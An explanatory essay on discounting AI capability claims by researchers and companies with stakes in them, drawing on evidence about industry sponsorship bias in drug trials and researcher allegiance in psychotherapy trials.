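# How much to discount AI capability claims from researchers invested in rival approaches

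## Who has a stake in claims about AI, and why it might matter

Most public claims about what artificial intelligence (AI) can do, cannot do or will soon do come from people who work on it. They know the subject best, but many also have a stake in it. A stake is anything a claimant gains or loses if others believe a claim, such as money, a career, a reputation or a long-held theory. A chief executive who predicts rapid progress usually owns shares whose price depends on the prediction, and a professor who predicts that the technology will stall may have spent decades on a competing one. Listeners who cannot check such claims must decide how far each one should change their beliefs. The discount is how much less they change their beliefs because of the claimant's stake.

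### Language models and their rivals

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, correcting the numbers slightly after each wrong guess. They then train it further on human ratings and on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The resulting systems, such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

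Scaling, which means improving a model by increasing its computing power, data or size, is expensive. Investors are committing trillions of dollars to developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, as the Associated Press reported in *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026). A great deal of money therefore depends on the technical question of whether scaling will take language models all the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work.

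Several other approaches compete with language models or add to them. One is the world model, which here means a system trained to predict how the physical world changes. Advocates argue that a machine learns too little about space, force and movement from text alone. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who founded the start-up World Labs, sorts world models into "renderers", which produce convincing scenes but are poorly suited to training robots, "simulators", which reproduce the physical structure of a place accurately enough for training, and "planners", which predict what a robot should do next.

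Richard Sutton helped to pioneer reinforcement learning from experience, in which a system acts, receives a reward signal and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. He wants agents that keep learning from their own experience instead of from human-made material. He estimates that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to the summary of his interview on the podcast of Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm (*Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*).

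Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit rules or logic. For example, a network might read a geometry problem while a rule-based engine derives the proof. Program synthesis is the search for a short program that reproduces a set of examples, so the answer is a rule a person can read and run. These approaches all overlap. Developers of language models rely heavily on reinforcement learning, and some program-synthesis systems use a language model to propose candidate programs. A researcher can therefore present their work as a rival to language models in a grant application while using language models to do it.

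### Who gains from which claim

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. Cameron (2026) reports in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* that its staff had options to buy about 1.8 billion shares, at an average of $2.91 each, plus more than 1.1 billion shares in other kinds of equity pay. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, these holdings were worth over $270 billion, in a company of about 5,300 people. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO*, put the average employee's wealth from the sale at more than $40 million. The estimates are rough (Fore counted at least 400 early hires with $100 million or more, while Cameron cited 600), but the sums are clearly very large. An employee who tells an interviewer that the next model will be far better is making a claim that could affect the value of their own savings.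 The seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which reduces their private gain, though the size of the gift still depends on the share price.

Founders of rival start-ups have the opposite interest. Li and Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found AMI Labs, have each raised roughly $1 billion for world-model companies, according to Fortune (2026). David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is valued at $5 billion and aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems, Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Sutton left the programmer John Carmack's company Keen in July 2026 to start his own laboratory, according to Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. Such companies need their backers to believe that language models will stall, or will at least leave a large market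 untouched. Otherwise the backers would spend less by waiting for the next language model. Once they invest, the backers have the same interest as the founders. Steve Jang, whose firm has put money into several world-model companies, told the Associated Press that he does not expect "one large, dense model to rule them all."

People who own no shares can also have a stake in claims about AI. Martial Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on robotics for more than four decades, and told the same reporters that picking up a coffee mug is "much more complex than just predicting the next word in a sentence." He may well be right, but the remark also helps make the case for funding robotics. A commentator who has told thousands of subscribers that language models are a dead end, or that they will transform the economy by a certain year, would find it embarrassing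 to change their mind. Forecasters are judged on their record, so one who gave a late date for AGI has a reason to define the term strictly when a candidate system appears.

Safety organisations raise money and win influence on the premise that AI will be powerful and dangerous. Like language-model companies, they therefore have a stake in high estimates of capability, even when the two strongly disagree on policy. A company's warning about its own model is harder to interpret, because it advertises the model's power but also invites regulation.

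### Money, career, public commitment and worldview

These stakes fall into four kinds. A financial stake is salary, equity or research funding. A career stake is the reputation, skills and students a person has gained by working on one method. A public commitment is a stated position that would be awkward to retract. A worldview is a broader picture of minds, machines or society, such as the conviction that intelligence requires a body or that technology firms always oversell. Researcher allegiance, a researcher's prior commitment to one of the theories or methods under comparison, can draw on all of the last three without any financial stake.

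People in medicine have argued for years over whether non-financial interests can count as conflicts of interest. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, say that most do not. They offer three rules of thumb. First, it must be possible in theory to eliminate a conflict of interest. An investigator can sell shares but cannot shed their disciplinary training. Second, a conflict creates bias in a consistent direction. Sponsorship favors the sponsor's product, whereas a scientist who wants fame can find it on either side of a dispute. Third, a conflict can spread far beyond one person, since a sponsor can amplify a view across a whole field.

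Bero and Grundy also worry that the idea of "intellectual conflicts of interest" can be misused. They cite a 2005 Scottish case in which a judge considered a tobacco company's well-paid witnesses less biased than the smoker's unpaid ones, because the unpaid experts had devoted their careers to the research. They also cite an analysis of American drug-advisory committees that had excluded experts for such conflicts. Every exclusion led to a decision that favoured industry, and no committee had excluded anyone for supporting a product.

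Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2017) make the main reply in *The dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine*. They see no meaningful conceptual difference between financial and non-financial interests, because a desire for status can compete with a duty to report accurately just as a fee can. They add that non-financial interests are not harmless just because they are harder to remove or measure. They also stress that the two often occur together. A promotion, for example, brings both income and prestige.

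The EXCEL heart trial shows how hard it can be to separate professional loyalties from financial interests. *Non-financial conflicts of interest in medicine* (Van Beersel Krejčíková, Korfitsen and colleagues, 2026) recounts how cardiologists and surgeons jointly compared stents, which cardiologists insert, with bypass surgery. After five years the combined rate of death, stroke and heart attack did not differ, but more patients had died in the stent group. The trial's manuscript played this down, and the chair of the surgical committee resigned. The cardiologists' professional loyalties favoured stents, as did the financial interests of the company that made the stents and sponsored the trial.

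Most journal articles on the subject take Wiersma's side. Bauer, Orchard and colleagues (2025), in *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research*, examined 206 articles and found that 96% treated non-financial interests as conflicts of interest, while 3% did not. This support is limited because about 45% of the articles were editorials, letters and similar opinion pieces. The 43 quantitative studies examined journals' policies and whether authors followed them, which provides little evidence about whether the interests bias anyone's results. The legal scholar Marc Rodwin objects to this view on practical grounds, as Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2025) summarise in *Understanding “interests”*. He argues that the law regulates only financial conflicts, and that people can easily avoid those, whereas intellectual commitments come with the work.

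Much of this dispute is about what institutions should forbid or require people to disclose. Someone weighing claims about AI has a narrower problem, for which the most useful of Bero and Grundy's rules is the one about direction. A listener who knows which conclusions a stake favors can discount claims that support them and give more weight to claims that oppose them. Ambition in general has no predictable direction, but the ambition of a particular researcher whose theory has been in print for twenty years usually does. A non-financial stake can therefore justify a discount whether or not anyone calls it a conflict of interest.

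### Selection and distortion

A researcher's beliefs can match their stake for two reasons. One is selection, in which people join the camp whose ideas they already accept. The other is distortion, in which belonging to a camp changes what they find or say.

Louis Castricato looks like a case of selection. The Associated Press reported that he was in his eighth year of studying language models when he began to feel that he was reaching a dead end. He then quit his doctorate at Brown University and founded the world-model company Overworld. By his own account, the doubt came before the company, so the company cannot have caused it. But his stake in the company could still sustain the doubt if language models later did better than he expected.

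How a listener should weigh researchers' opinions depends on whether their views led them to their employer or their stake distorts what they say. Suppose sixty of a hundred equally careful researchers expect scaling to keep working and join language-model companies, while the other forty found rivals. Every firm is then unanimous, though nobody has changed their mind. Each researcher's opinion deserves the same weight as before, but the agreement within a firm is not evidence, because those who disagreed never applied. If a stake distorts what a researcher says, that researcher's own statement is less informative, and the listener should discount it.

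A person who changes their view on joining a company may have adopted the new employer's view, or may have joined because their own had already changed, and in practice the two are difficult to tell apart. The medical literature has the same problem. Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues describe the evidence on the impact of non-financial interests as a small number of observational studies, open to reverse causality and rarely replicated. Statements made before the stake existed are the best evidence a listener is likely to find, and researchers with long publication records have left many of them.

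Excluding everyone with a stake would probably leave the people who know the least, because expertise and non-financial interests tend to grow together, as Bauer and colleagues note. Employees of AI companies, for example, have a greater stake than outsiders but are often better informed, because they have seen results that outsiders have not.

### The charge of fallacy

One objection to considering researchers' stakes is that rejecting a claim because of its source is the genetic fallacy. A person's motives don't determine whether their claim is true, and showing that they had a motive doesn't show that it influenced them. In 1941, C. S. Lewis mocked a common version of this fallacy as "Bulverism", the habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how they came to be wrong.

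A speaker's stake in a claim doesn't matter when the listener can check the argument. If a critic of language models publishes a set of problems and anyone can run the models on them, the critic's start-up has no bearing on the score. The same is true when a company publishes a proof that a computer can verify. But many claims about AI are testimony, such as a laboratory's description of a model it has not released or a veteran researcher's judgment that an approach has no future. The listener's only reason to believe such a claim is that the speaker is probably right, so evidence about the speaker's reliability is directly relevant.

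In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) imagines a person resting in a parked car with closed eyes, listening to someone nearby describe the make and colour of each passing vehicle. The listener then opens their eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. This discovery removes the reason for believing the descriptions but doesn't show that any of them are false. Discounting a claim because the speaker has a stake in it usually just weakens the reason for believing it. Even a total discount only returns the listener to what they believed before hearing the claim, so treating it as support for the opposite claim is a fallacy.

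### What a novice can go on

Goldman is more broadly concerned with novices who lack the knowledge to judge between two disagreeing experts. Many of the experts' statements are "esoteric", meaning the novice cannot tell whether they are true. The novice therefore usually cannot rely on direct justification, which means accepting a conclusion because they can see that the premises are true and support it. They can still use indirect justification by looking for signs that one expert is more likely to be right. Goldman lists five sources of such signs: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals and credentials, evidence of interests and biases, and track records.

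Experts' arguments help a novice judge between them, even when the novice cannot fully follow the arguments. If one expert answers every point and the other leaves objections unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Fluency is a poor guide, since debaters can rehearse it.

Agreement is easy to overrate, and Goldman shows why with a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y stand for the facts that two experts believe it. The ratio for both together is

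[P(X | H) ÷ P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) ÷ P(Y | X and not H)].

Suppose the first expert would believe H with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false. The first bracket is then 2. If the second expert follows the first nine times in ten whether or not H is true, the second bracket is 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or 1, and the second opinion adds no evidence. If the second expert reached the view independently and is equally reliable, the ratio rises to 4. Five hundred colleagues who share an employer, see the same internal results and eat together fall somewhere between these cases, as do the former students of one critic.

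Goldman argues that a novice may trust one expert over another if the novice has excellent evidence that the other is biased, no such evidence about the first, and nothing else to go on. Disputes about AI rarely meet those conditions, because both sides usually have something to lose. Goldman worries more about a bias that runs through a whole research community, such as a habit of overstating results to outsiders to win funds, because the members' agreement then conceals the problem. Experts are also prone to ordinary errors of judgement. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues from empirical studies that they are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices.

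Using these signs can itself take expertise, because the novice has to judge whether a rebuttal really answered the point and which outsiders are competent to appraise the experts. Track records partly avoid this problem, and Goldman thinks they may be the novice's best evidence. A claim that only experts can assess now may become easy for anyone to check later. Few people can work out today whether an eclipse will darken Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. Some claims about AI can be checked much sooner. If a researcher says that no language model will pass a named test by next December, a novice can read the result in January. Sutton's estimate that language models represent a quarter of intelligence can't be checked this way, because researchers have no agreed way to measure a quarter of intelligence. A company's promise of AGI by a certain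 year has the same problem until somebody defines the term.

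## How much funding shifts the results of drug trials

Medical researchers have long measured how much a financial stake changes what researchers report. Drug companies pay for many of the trials that test their own products, while governments, charities and universities pay for others. The sponsorship effect is the difference in reported results between studies funded by an interested party and comparable studies funded by others. It is hard to measure mostly because it is hard to establish which studies are comparable.

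### The average gap

The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) pooled the evidence published up to early 2015. Cochrane is an international network that reviews medical research. The reviewers found 75 papers, each comparing industry-sponsored drug or device studies with studies that had no industry sponsor. The team included Lisa Bero, who had recently argued that most non-financial interests are not conflicts of interest, so the reviewers had their own views about funding.

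The reviewers summarised the gap as a risk ratio, the share of sponsored studies with a favourable outcome divided by the same share among other studies. A ratio of 1 would mean funding made no difference. The ratio was 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) for favourable results on how well the treatment worked, based on 25 papers, and 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) for favourable overall conclusions, based on 29 papers. The reviewers graded the evidence as moderate in quality for treatment results and low for conclusions. Only four papers compared results on harms, and their pooled estimate was too imprecise to use.

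A risk ratio means little without a base rate, which here is the share of independent trials that favour the new treatment. One half is a reasonable figure, since *For-Profit Trials Show Positive Outcomes More Often Than Non-Profits, JAMA Study Finds*, in the Pink Sheet, gives 49% for trials with non-profit sponsors. If 50 of every 100 independent trials favour the new drug, a ratio of 1.27 implies that about 64 of every 100 sponsored trials do (confidence interval about 59 to 69). If the funder were the only difference between the two groups, 14 of those 64 favourable results, or a little over a fifth, would not have been favourable under independent funding. The same calculation gives 67 in 100 for favourable conclusions. The 1.27 ratio cannot hold at every base rate, since at 80% it would predict more than 100 favourable trials in 100.

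Lundh and colleagues also checked whether sponsored studies were of lower quality, using a standard list of things that can bias a trial, such as a flawed method of assigning patients to treatments or a failure to follow them to the end. Sponsored studies did no worse on any of these, and did better on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who receives which treatment. The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias which the standard checks cannot explain. The checks cover how well a trial answered its question, so they can miss bias that arises when a sponsor chooses an easy question or runs two trials and publishes only one.

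Conclusions also matched results less often in sponsored papers than in independent ones, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) from six papers. If conclusions matched results in 90 of 100 independent papers, they would match in about 75 of 100 sponsored ones.

None of this proves that the money caused the gap. Companies know a lot about their own drugs and may mainly fund trials of the ones likely to work. Sponsored trials would then have better results even if everyone reported them honestly.

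### The same two drugs under different funders

Tamar Oostrom, a health economist at Ohio State University, found a way around this problem in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024). Different funders often test the same pair of drugs, so Oostrom compared the results of those trials. When two of them disagree, the cause cannot be that one sponsor had a better drug or picked a weaker drug to compare it with.

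The drug company Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and paid for trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac over the next decade and a half. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

Three trials are too few to support a general conclusion, so Oostrom made the same comparison across many trials of psychiatric drugs. Two large reviews had already collected nearly every available double-blind trial of 21 antidepressants and 14 antipsychotics. (In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the staff know who is taking which drug.) The main analysis covered 509 published trials with 1,215 treatment arms (groups of patients who receive the same treatment). Oostrom counted an arm as sponsored if the drug's maker or marketer funded the trial, employed an author, supplied the data through its website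 or appeared in the authors' disclosures.

The trials of the antidepressant paroxetine against placebo show how the calculation works. Patients "responded" if their depression score fell by at least half. In sponsored trials, 47% of patients on paroxetine and 31% of those on placebo responded, a lead of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, the figures were 25% and 23%, a lead of 2 points. The sponsorship effect is the difference between the two leads, 14 points. Subtracting the placebo rate matters because patients in the sponsored trials responded more often on both paroxetine and placebo.

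To combine all the drugs, Oostrom put their results on a common scale and fitted the equation

efficacy = α + β × sponsored + controls + a separate constant for each drug in each pair.

With separate constants, the equation compares each drug only with itself, tested against the same alternative. The estimate of β, the sponsorship effect, was 0.17 standard deviations (standard error 0.052, 95% interval roughly 0.07 to 0.27). That is about half of the average arm's lead over the placebo, or over the weakest drug in the comparison, which was 0.35. Sponsored arms were also 10 percentage points more likely to show a statistically significant advantage (the average was 24%) and 28 points more likely to be the best in their trial (the average was 39%). When Oostrom gave large trials more weight, the effect fell to 0.10, which suggests that small trials contribute much of it.

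The effect also depended on who paid for the other trials. For drug pairs with at least one trial that had no industry sponsor, the estimate was 0.16 and the average lead was 0.41. For pairs that only companies had tested, the estimate was 0.25 and the average lead was 0.30. Oostrom's explanation is that an independent funder doesn't care which drug wins, while a rival company wants the first company's drug to lose. A comparison of two rivals' claims therefore includes both of their biases, so the gap between the claims can be larger than the error in either one.

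### Design or publication

A sponsor could produce this effect by designing or running its trials differently, or by choosing which results to publish. Oostrom tested both explanations.

Trials of the same pair were similar in length, dose, size and the severity of patients' illness whoever paid for them, though the sponsored ones had slightly older patients and took place about four years earlier. Adjusting for all the recorded features only reduced the estimated sponsorship effect from 0.171 to 0.163. Oostrom also predicted how well each drug should have done given the features of its trial. These predictions accounted for 4% of the sponsorship effect, but the uncertainty is large, and design could account for as much as 45%.

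The evidence was stronger for publication bias, the tendency to publish favourable results and withhold unfavourable ones. Oostrom had data on 77 unpublished trials. For each extra standard deviation of efficacy, a sponsored arm was 15 percentage points more likely to be in a published trial. For other arms the increase was 3 points, which could easily be chance.

How much of the sponsorship effect publication bias explains depends on how many trials are missing. Adding the 77 unpublished trials reduced the effect by 20%. But many more are probably missing, because Oostrom found results for just 23% of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. If each of the 77 represents four unpublished trials, the reduction is about 50%. If every trial in the sample represents four, and all the missing ones resemble the 77, the reduction is about 90%. This last calculation counts each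 unpublished trial 19 times, and Oostrom calls it a "back-of-the-envelope exercise". Publication bias probably explains most of the effect, but nobody has measured the exact share.

If companies were hiding bad results, making trials harder to hide should have shrunk the effect. Preregistration is a public, dated record of a study's hypotheses, methods and analysis, made before the results are known. In 2005 a committee of leading medical editors began refusing to publish trials that had not been registered. The sponsorship effect was 0.22 in trials published before the change and about 0.07 in those published after it. Among preregistered trials the estimate was zero, but this comparison is weaker because only 12% of the sample was preregistered and the difference from other trials was significant only at the 10% level. The decline fits the publication-bias explanation, but preregistration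 may not have caused all of it, since a 2007 American law also required many trials to report their results and expectations about openness were rising generally.

Oostrom's inference has other limits. The comparison works only if trials of the same pair are otherwise equivalent tests, and the published papers left out some details, such as how closely staff monitored patients. Adjusting for the years since a drug's approval lowers the estimate slightly, to 0.135. For antipsychotics alone, the estimate was 0.09, which could be due to chance. Doctors score psychiatric symptoms by judgement, which leaves more room for bias than a blood test would. Kush Dhody, who runs the contract research company Amarex, warned in Drug Discovery News' *Sponsorship effect* that the findings may not carry over to other kinds of drug. Such companies earn their living from sponsored trials, but the warning is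 sound, and Oostrom's paper raises the same issue.

### Three drugs that beat one another

Sponsored trials can contradict one another. For *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), Heres, Davis and colleagues took the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials that compared newer antipsychotics. They replaced the drugs' names with "Drug A" and "Drug B" and removed the doses. Two doctors who did not know the sponsors then judged which drug each abstract favoured. The doctors agreed every time, and chose the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30. Peer review did not help, as 19 of the 21 peer-reviewed abstracts favoured the sponsor's drug.

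Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which company paid. Selective funding cannot easily explain this, although a company that pays only for trials it expects to win could have a favorable record without distorting any results.

The three claims in the title form a circle, so they cannot be a true ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics*, which later analysed 78 studies with 13,558 participants, found that olanzapine reduced symptoms more than risperidone, and that both reduced them more than quetiapine. At least for symptoms, then, only the claim that quetiapine beats olanzapine was wrong. A reader could not have identified the wrong claim from knowing who paid for each trial. An abstract can also favour a drug for its milder side effects, so some of the contradictions may have come from what each company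 chose to emphasise.

### How a sponsor's drug comes out ahead

The simplest way to favour a drug in a trial is to compare it with a weak rival treatment. Oostrom found that companies test their drugs against worse competitors, and that they also fund trials of more effective drugs. The estimate of 0.17 excludes both effects because it compares only trials of the same pair of drugs. Readers who don't make this correction will therefore see a larger advantage for sponsored drugs in the published trials. Weak baselines in machine learning make a new method look better in the same way.

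A company can also choose a strong rival drug and give it at the wrong dose. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues, 2025), a guide to writing trial protocols, explains that too low a dose makes the rival look ineffective and too high a dose makes it look harmful. Heres and colleagues found possible examples of both. Several competitors' trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg a day, although 20 mg was the most effective dose. Others allowed up to 12 mg of risperidone, although studies from the mid-1990s had found that the best range was 4 to 8 mg and that higher doses added side effects but no benefit. A short trial also favours a drug that reaches its full dose quickly over one that needs a slow build-up.

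The choice of patients can have a similar effect. Risperidone had been on sale for years when some of its competitors arrived, so a trial might recruit people whom risperidone had already failed to help. Researchers seldom reported whether they had excluded such patients.

Heres and colleagues stress that they cannot prove any of these choices changed a result. They say most were subtle and did not look like attempts to mislead. Oostrom found that dose explained almost none of the sponsorship effect, although three-quarters of those data came from antidepressants. Weak dosing can tilt a trial, but nobody has shown that it accounts for much of the average sponsorship effect.

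The evidence on unpublished trials is stronger. Hróbjartsson and colleagues report that unfavourable results go unpublished mainly because investigators and sponsors never submit them, and less often because journals reject them. Of 326 trials that ethics committees approved in 2012, 70 were still unpublished ten years later. But companies no longer perform worst on every measure. In the same sample, they had posted results in a public registry for 150 of their 179 trials, while academic and other independent investigators had done so for 23 of 147.

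Finally, authors can draw conclusions that go beyond their results. Heres and colleagues found reports that described the sponsor's good results in detail and left the bad ones to a brief sentence at the end, or omitted them. Some trials aimed only to show that a new drug was "not inferior" to an older one, which required just over 60% of the older drug's effect. A reader who saw only the conclusion might think the two were equally good. Conclusions can also go beyond the results in studies that combine many trials to rank several treatments. *Does type of funding affect reporting in network meta-analysis?* (2023) found that company-funded analyses were more likely to recommend the sponsor's product, although their estimates of its benefit were not significantly larger.

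Medical researchers call this kind of overstatement spin, and it also appears in trials that companies did not fund. *Spin reporting is common in pilot and feasibility trials* (2026), a study of hip and knee replacement research, found some spin in 22 of 23 industry-funded trials and 16 of 21 trials with non-profit funding. It also cites a large meta-analysis by Chiu and colleagues that found no clear difference by funder, with a ratio of 1.08 (0.87 to 1.34).

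### Estimates since the Cochrane review

More recent work has cast some doubt on how much funding changes the effect sizes that trials report. In *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023) examined 2,725 trials from 264 meta-analyses, comparing trials only with others on the same medical question. They calculated a ratio of odds ratios, where a figure below 1 means that commercially funded trials exaggerate the benefit. The overall ratio was 0.95, with an interval of 0.85 to 1.06, so there may be no exaggeration.

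Nejstgaard and colleagues found a difference when they separated funding from influence over the trial. In studies that looked only at whether a company had paid, the ratio was 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17). In studies that looked at whether the funder was likely to have influenced the design, conduct, analysis or reporting, it was 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97). At that ratio, if independent trials found that a drug cut the odds of death by 20%, trials with a high risk of such influence would on average find a cut of about 30%. The comparison was planned in advance, but Nejstgaard and colleagues say that other researchers need to confirm the result. *Conclusions of clinical trials assessing monoclonal antibodies and sponsored by pharmaceutical industry* (2024), a small study of 82 trials, found a similar pattern. The drug was favoured in 81% of trials where the funder owned the data and publication rights, compared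 with 63% where it did not.

These results show a smaller funding effect than Oostrom's. One possible reason is that the label "commercial funding" can cover trials paid for by a competitor as well as those paid for by the drug's maker, and the two biases would partly cancel. Oostrom avoided this problem by recording which drug each funder wanted to win. The two studies also cover different diseases, and funding bias may be unusually strong in psychiatry.

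A larger project may settle whether commercial funding is linked to larger estimated effects. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, describes a database of 4,936 trials. A preliminary analysis of its largest part gave a ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), a modest but fairly clear exaggeration. The main results were expected in 2026, according to Cochrane Denmark & CEBMO's *Annual Report 2025*. The 2025 protocol guide describes the link between industry funding and favourable conclusions as established and the link with larger effects as "less certain".

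Recent counts also find favourable results more often in industry-funded trials. In *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), on hand surgery, the main result was positive in 46.9% of industry-funded trials and 37.3% of unfunded ones. The ratio, 1.26, is almost the same as the Cochrane estimate, but the sample is so small that the gap could easily have arisen by chance. In *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism* (2025), 10 of 15 industry trials were positive, compared with 15 of 35 investigator-initiated trials. That ratio is about 1.56, but 50 trials are too few to estimate it precisely.

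Favourable results are even more common among the most cited trials. Siena and colleagues (2023), in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, found that 92% of the trials funded by industry alone favoured the sponsor's treatment, as did 80% of those with mixed funding. This is probably partly because doctors cite successes more than failures. Even so, someone who hears only about the best-known trials learns little from the success of one of them.

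Researchers' financial ties to drug companies may matter separately from who funded the trial. Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite a study of 190 trials in which the odds of a positive result were about 3.2 times as high when the investigators had financial ties to the company. If half of the trials without such ties were positive, about 76% of the trials with ties would be. Adjusting for who funded the trial did not weaken the association. The association may not be causal, because companies could seek out investigators who already believe in a drug, or investigators could accept fees only from companies whose drugs impress them.

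## How much researchers' allegiance shifts results

A researcher can badly want a treatment to succeed even when nobody is paying for that result. Psychotherapy is a good field for studying this, because the people who test a talking therapy are often its inventors, and few talking therapies have a company backing them.

According to Maddox and Berle's *Allegiance effects in cognitive processing therapy (CPT) for posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (2024), the psychologist Lester Luborsky suggested in 1975 that researchers who believed in one therapy could unintentionally distort a comparison. They might choose a weak rival therapy, train their own therapists more thoroughly, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Blinding offers little protection, because therapists always know which therapy they are giving.

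### How allegiance is coded

Researchers almost never declare their allegiance. Maddox and Berle cite a survey of 1,198 psychotherapy trials in which 793 had an author with an allegiance to a therapy under test, but only 25 disclosed it. Anyone studying the effect therefore has to infer allegiance, usually by looking for signs of it in the trial report, reading the authors' earlier publications, asking colleagues who know the authors, or asking the authors themselves.

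Most recent studies judge allegiance from the trial report. Maddox and Berle used a seven-item scale that is applied to each therapy in a trial. Coders add a point if an author developed or advocates the therapy, and another if the authors also supervised, extensively trained or served as its therapists. They add further points if its therapists had more training or supervision than the other therapy's, and if its patients had more face-to-face time. They subtract a point if the supervisor was not a recognised expert in the therapy, if the authors altered the therapy in a way that should weaken it, or if they forbade therapists to respond as a reasonable therapist would. The trial's allegiance score is the difference between the two therapies' totals.

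This scale mixes what researchers believed with what they did. Extra training for one group of therapists would probably improve that group's results even if the researcher had no preference, so a link between the score and the results does not show that belief caused the results.

The allegiance expressed in a paper may also reflect its results, because authors often write the paper after seeing them, and a good result can lead to an enthusiastic introduction. Maddox and Berle describe a 1985 check by Berman and colleagues, who compared the allegiance in researchers' current papers with that in their earlier ones and found no significant difference. This is reassuring, but it is only one check.

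### Estimates from 1999 to 2015

The largest estimate comes from Luborsky, Diguer and colleagues (1999), in *The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances*. They reviewed 29 studies that compared treatments and rated each researcher's allegiance from the published report, colleagues' opinions and the researcher's own account. Together, the three ratings explained 69% of the variance in outcomes, a correlation of about 0.83. If that figure were right, a reader could usually predict which therapy would do better just by knowing which one the researcher favored.

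That estimate is probably much too high. The sample was small, and the colleagues and researchers gave their ratings after the trials ended, so a researcher whose therapy had won might well have remembered believing in it all along.

Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013), in *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*, combined 30 meta-analyses of the link between allegiance and outcome. The average correlation was 0.262. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance explained, so allegiance accounts for about 7% of the variation in results between trials.

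If the trials are split into halves by researchers' allegiance to a therapy, and both allegiance and results follow bell curves, a correlation of this size means that about 58% of the high-allegiance half would have better-than-median results for that therapy, compared with 42% of the low-allegiance half. With Luborsky's correlation, the split would be about 81% to 19%. On Munder's figure, knowing a researcher's allegiance only slightly improves a guess about the result of one trial.

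The correlation can also miss bias completely, because it depends on differences between trials. If every researcher in a field favoured the same therapy equally, all their results could be inflated and the correlation would still be zero. Comparing language-model companies only with one another could likewise miss a bias they all share.

Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues (2015) estimated the size of the inflation more directly in *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy*. They took 30 Cochrane meta-analyses containing 240 trials and, within each meta-analysis, compared the trials that had an allegiant author with those that did not. Two coders judged allegiance without looking at the results. The researchers could not use nine other meta-analyses because every trial in them had an allegiant author.

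The odds ratio in favour of the therapy was 1.31 times as large in the allegiant trials (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). Dragioti and colleagues describe this as effects about 30% larger, but the 30% applies to the odds ratio, not the number of patients who recover. Suppose 30% of patients recover without the therapy, and trials by neutral researchers find that it doubles the odds of recovery. Neutral trials would then report that 46% of treated patients recover, and allegiant trials 53%.

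A ratio of 1.31 corresponds to a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations in patients' symptoms, with an interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.28. Oostrom's estimate for drug sponsorship was 0.17, so allegiance and sponsorship may have similar effects. But the allegiance estimate is imprecise, and it comes mainly from comparisons with waiting lists, usual care and similar controls. Dragioti and colleagues excluded direct comparisons between two therapies, in which a researcher may favour one therapy and also want it to beat the other.

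Munder's correlation and Dragioti's ratio could easily describe the same bias. A correlation of 0.262 implies that allegiant and neutral trials differ by about half of the typical spread among trials. If we assume, purely for illustration, that this spread is 0.3 standard deviations of patients' symptoms, the difference would be about 0.16.

### Where the effect is larger, smaller or absent

Results varied widely around this average. In 12 of Dragioti's 30 meta-analyses, the neutral trials reported the larger benefit. The ratio was 2.39 (1.15 to 4.99) when an author had both developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists. When authors had only trained or supervised the therapists, or showed weaker signs of allegiance, it was 0.64 (0.31 to 1.30), which is no sign of inflation. Inventors may therefore need a larger discount than other supporters, although the 2.39 figure comes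 from just six meta-analyses.

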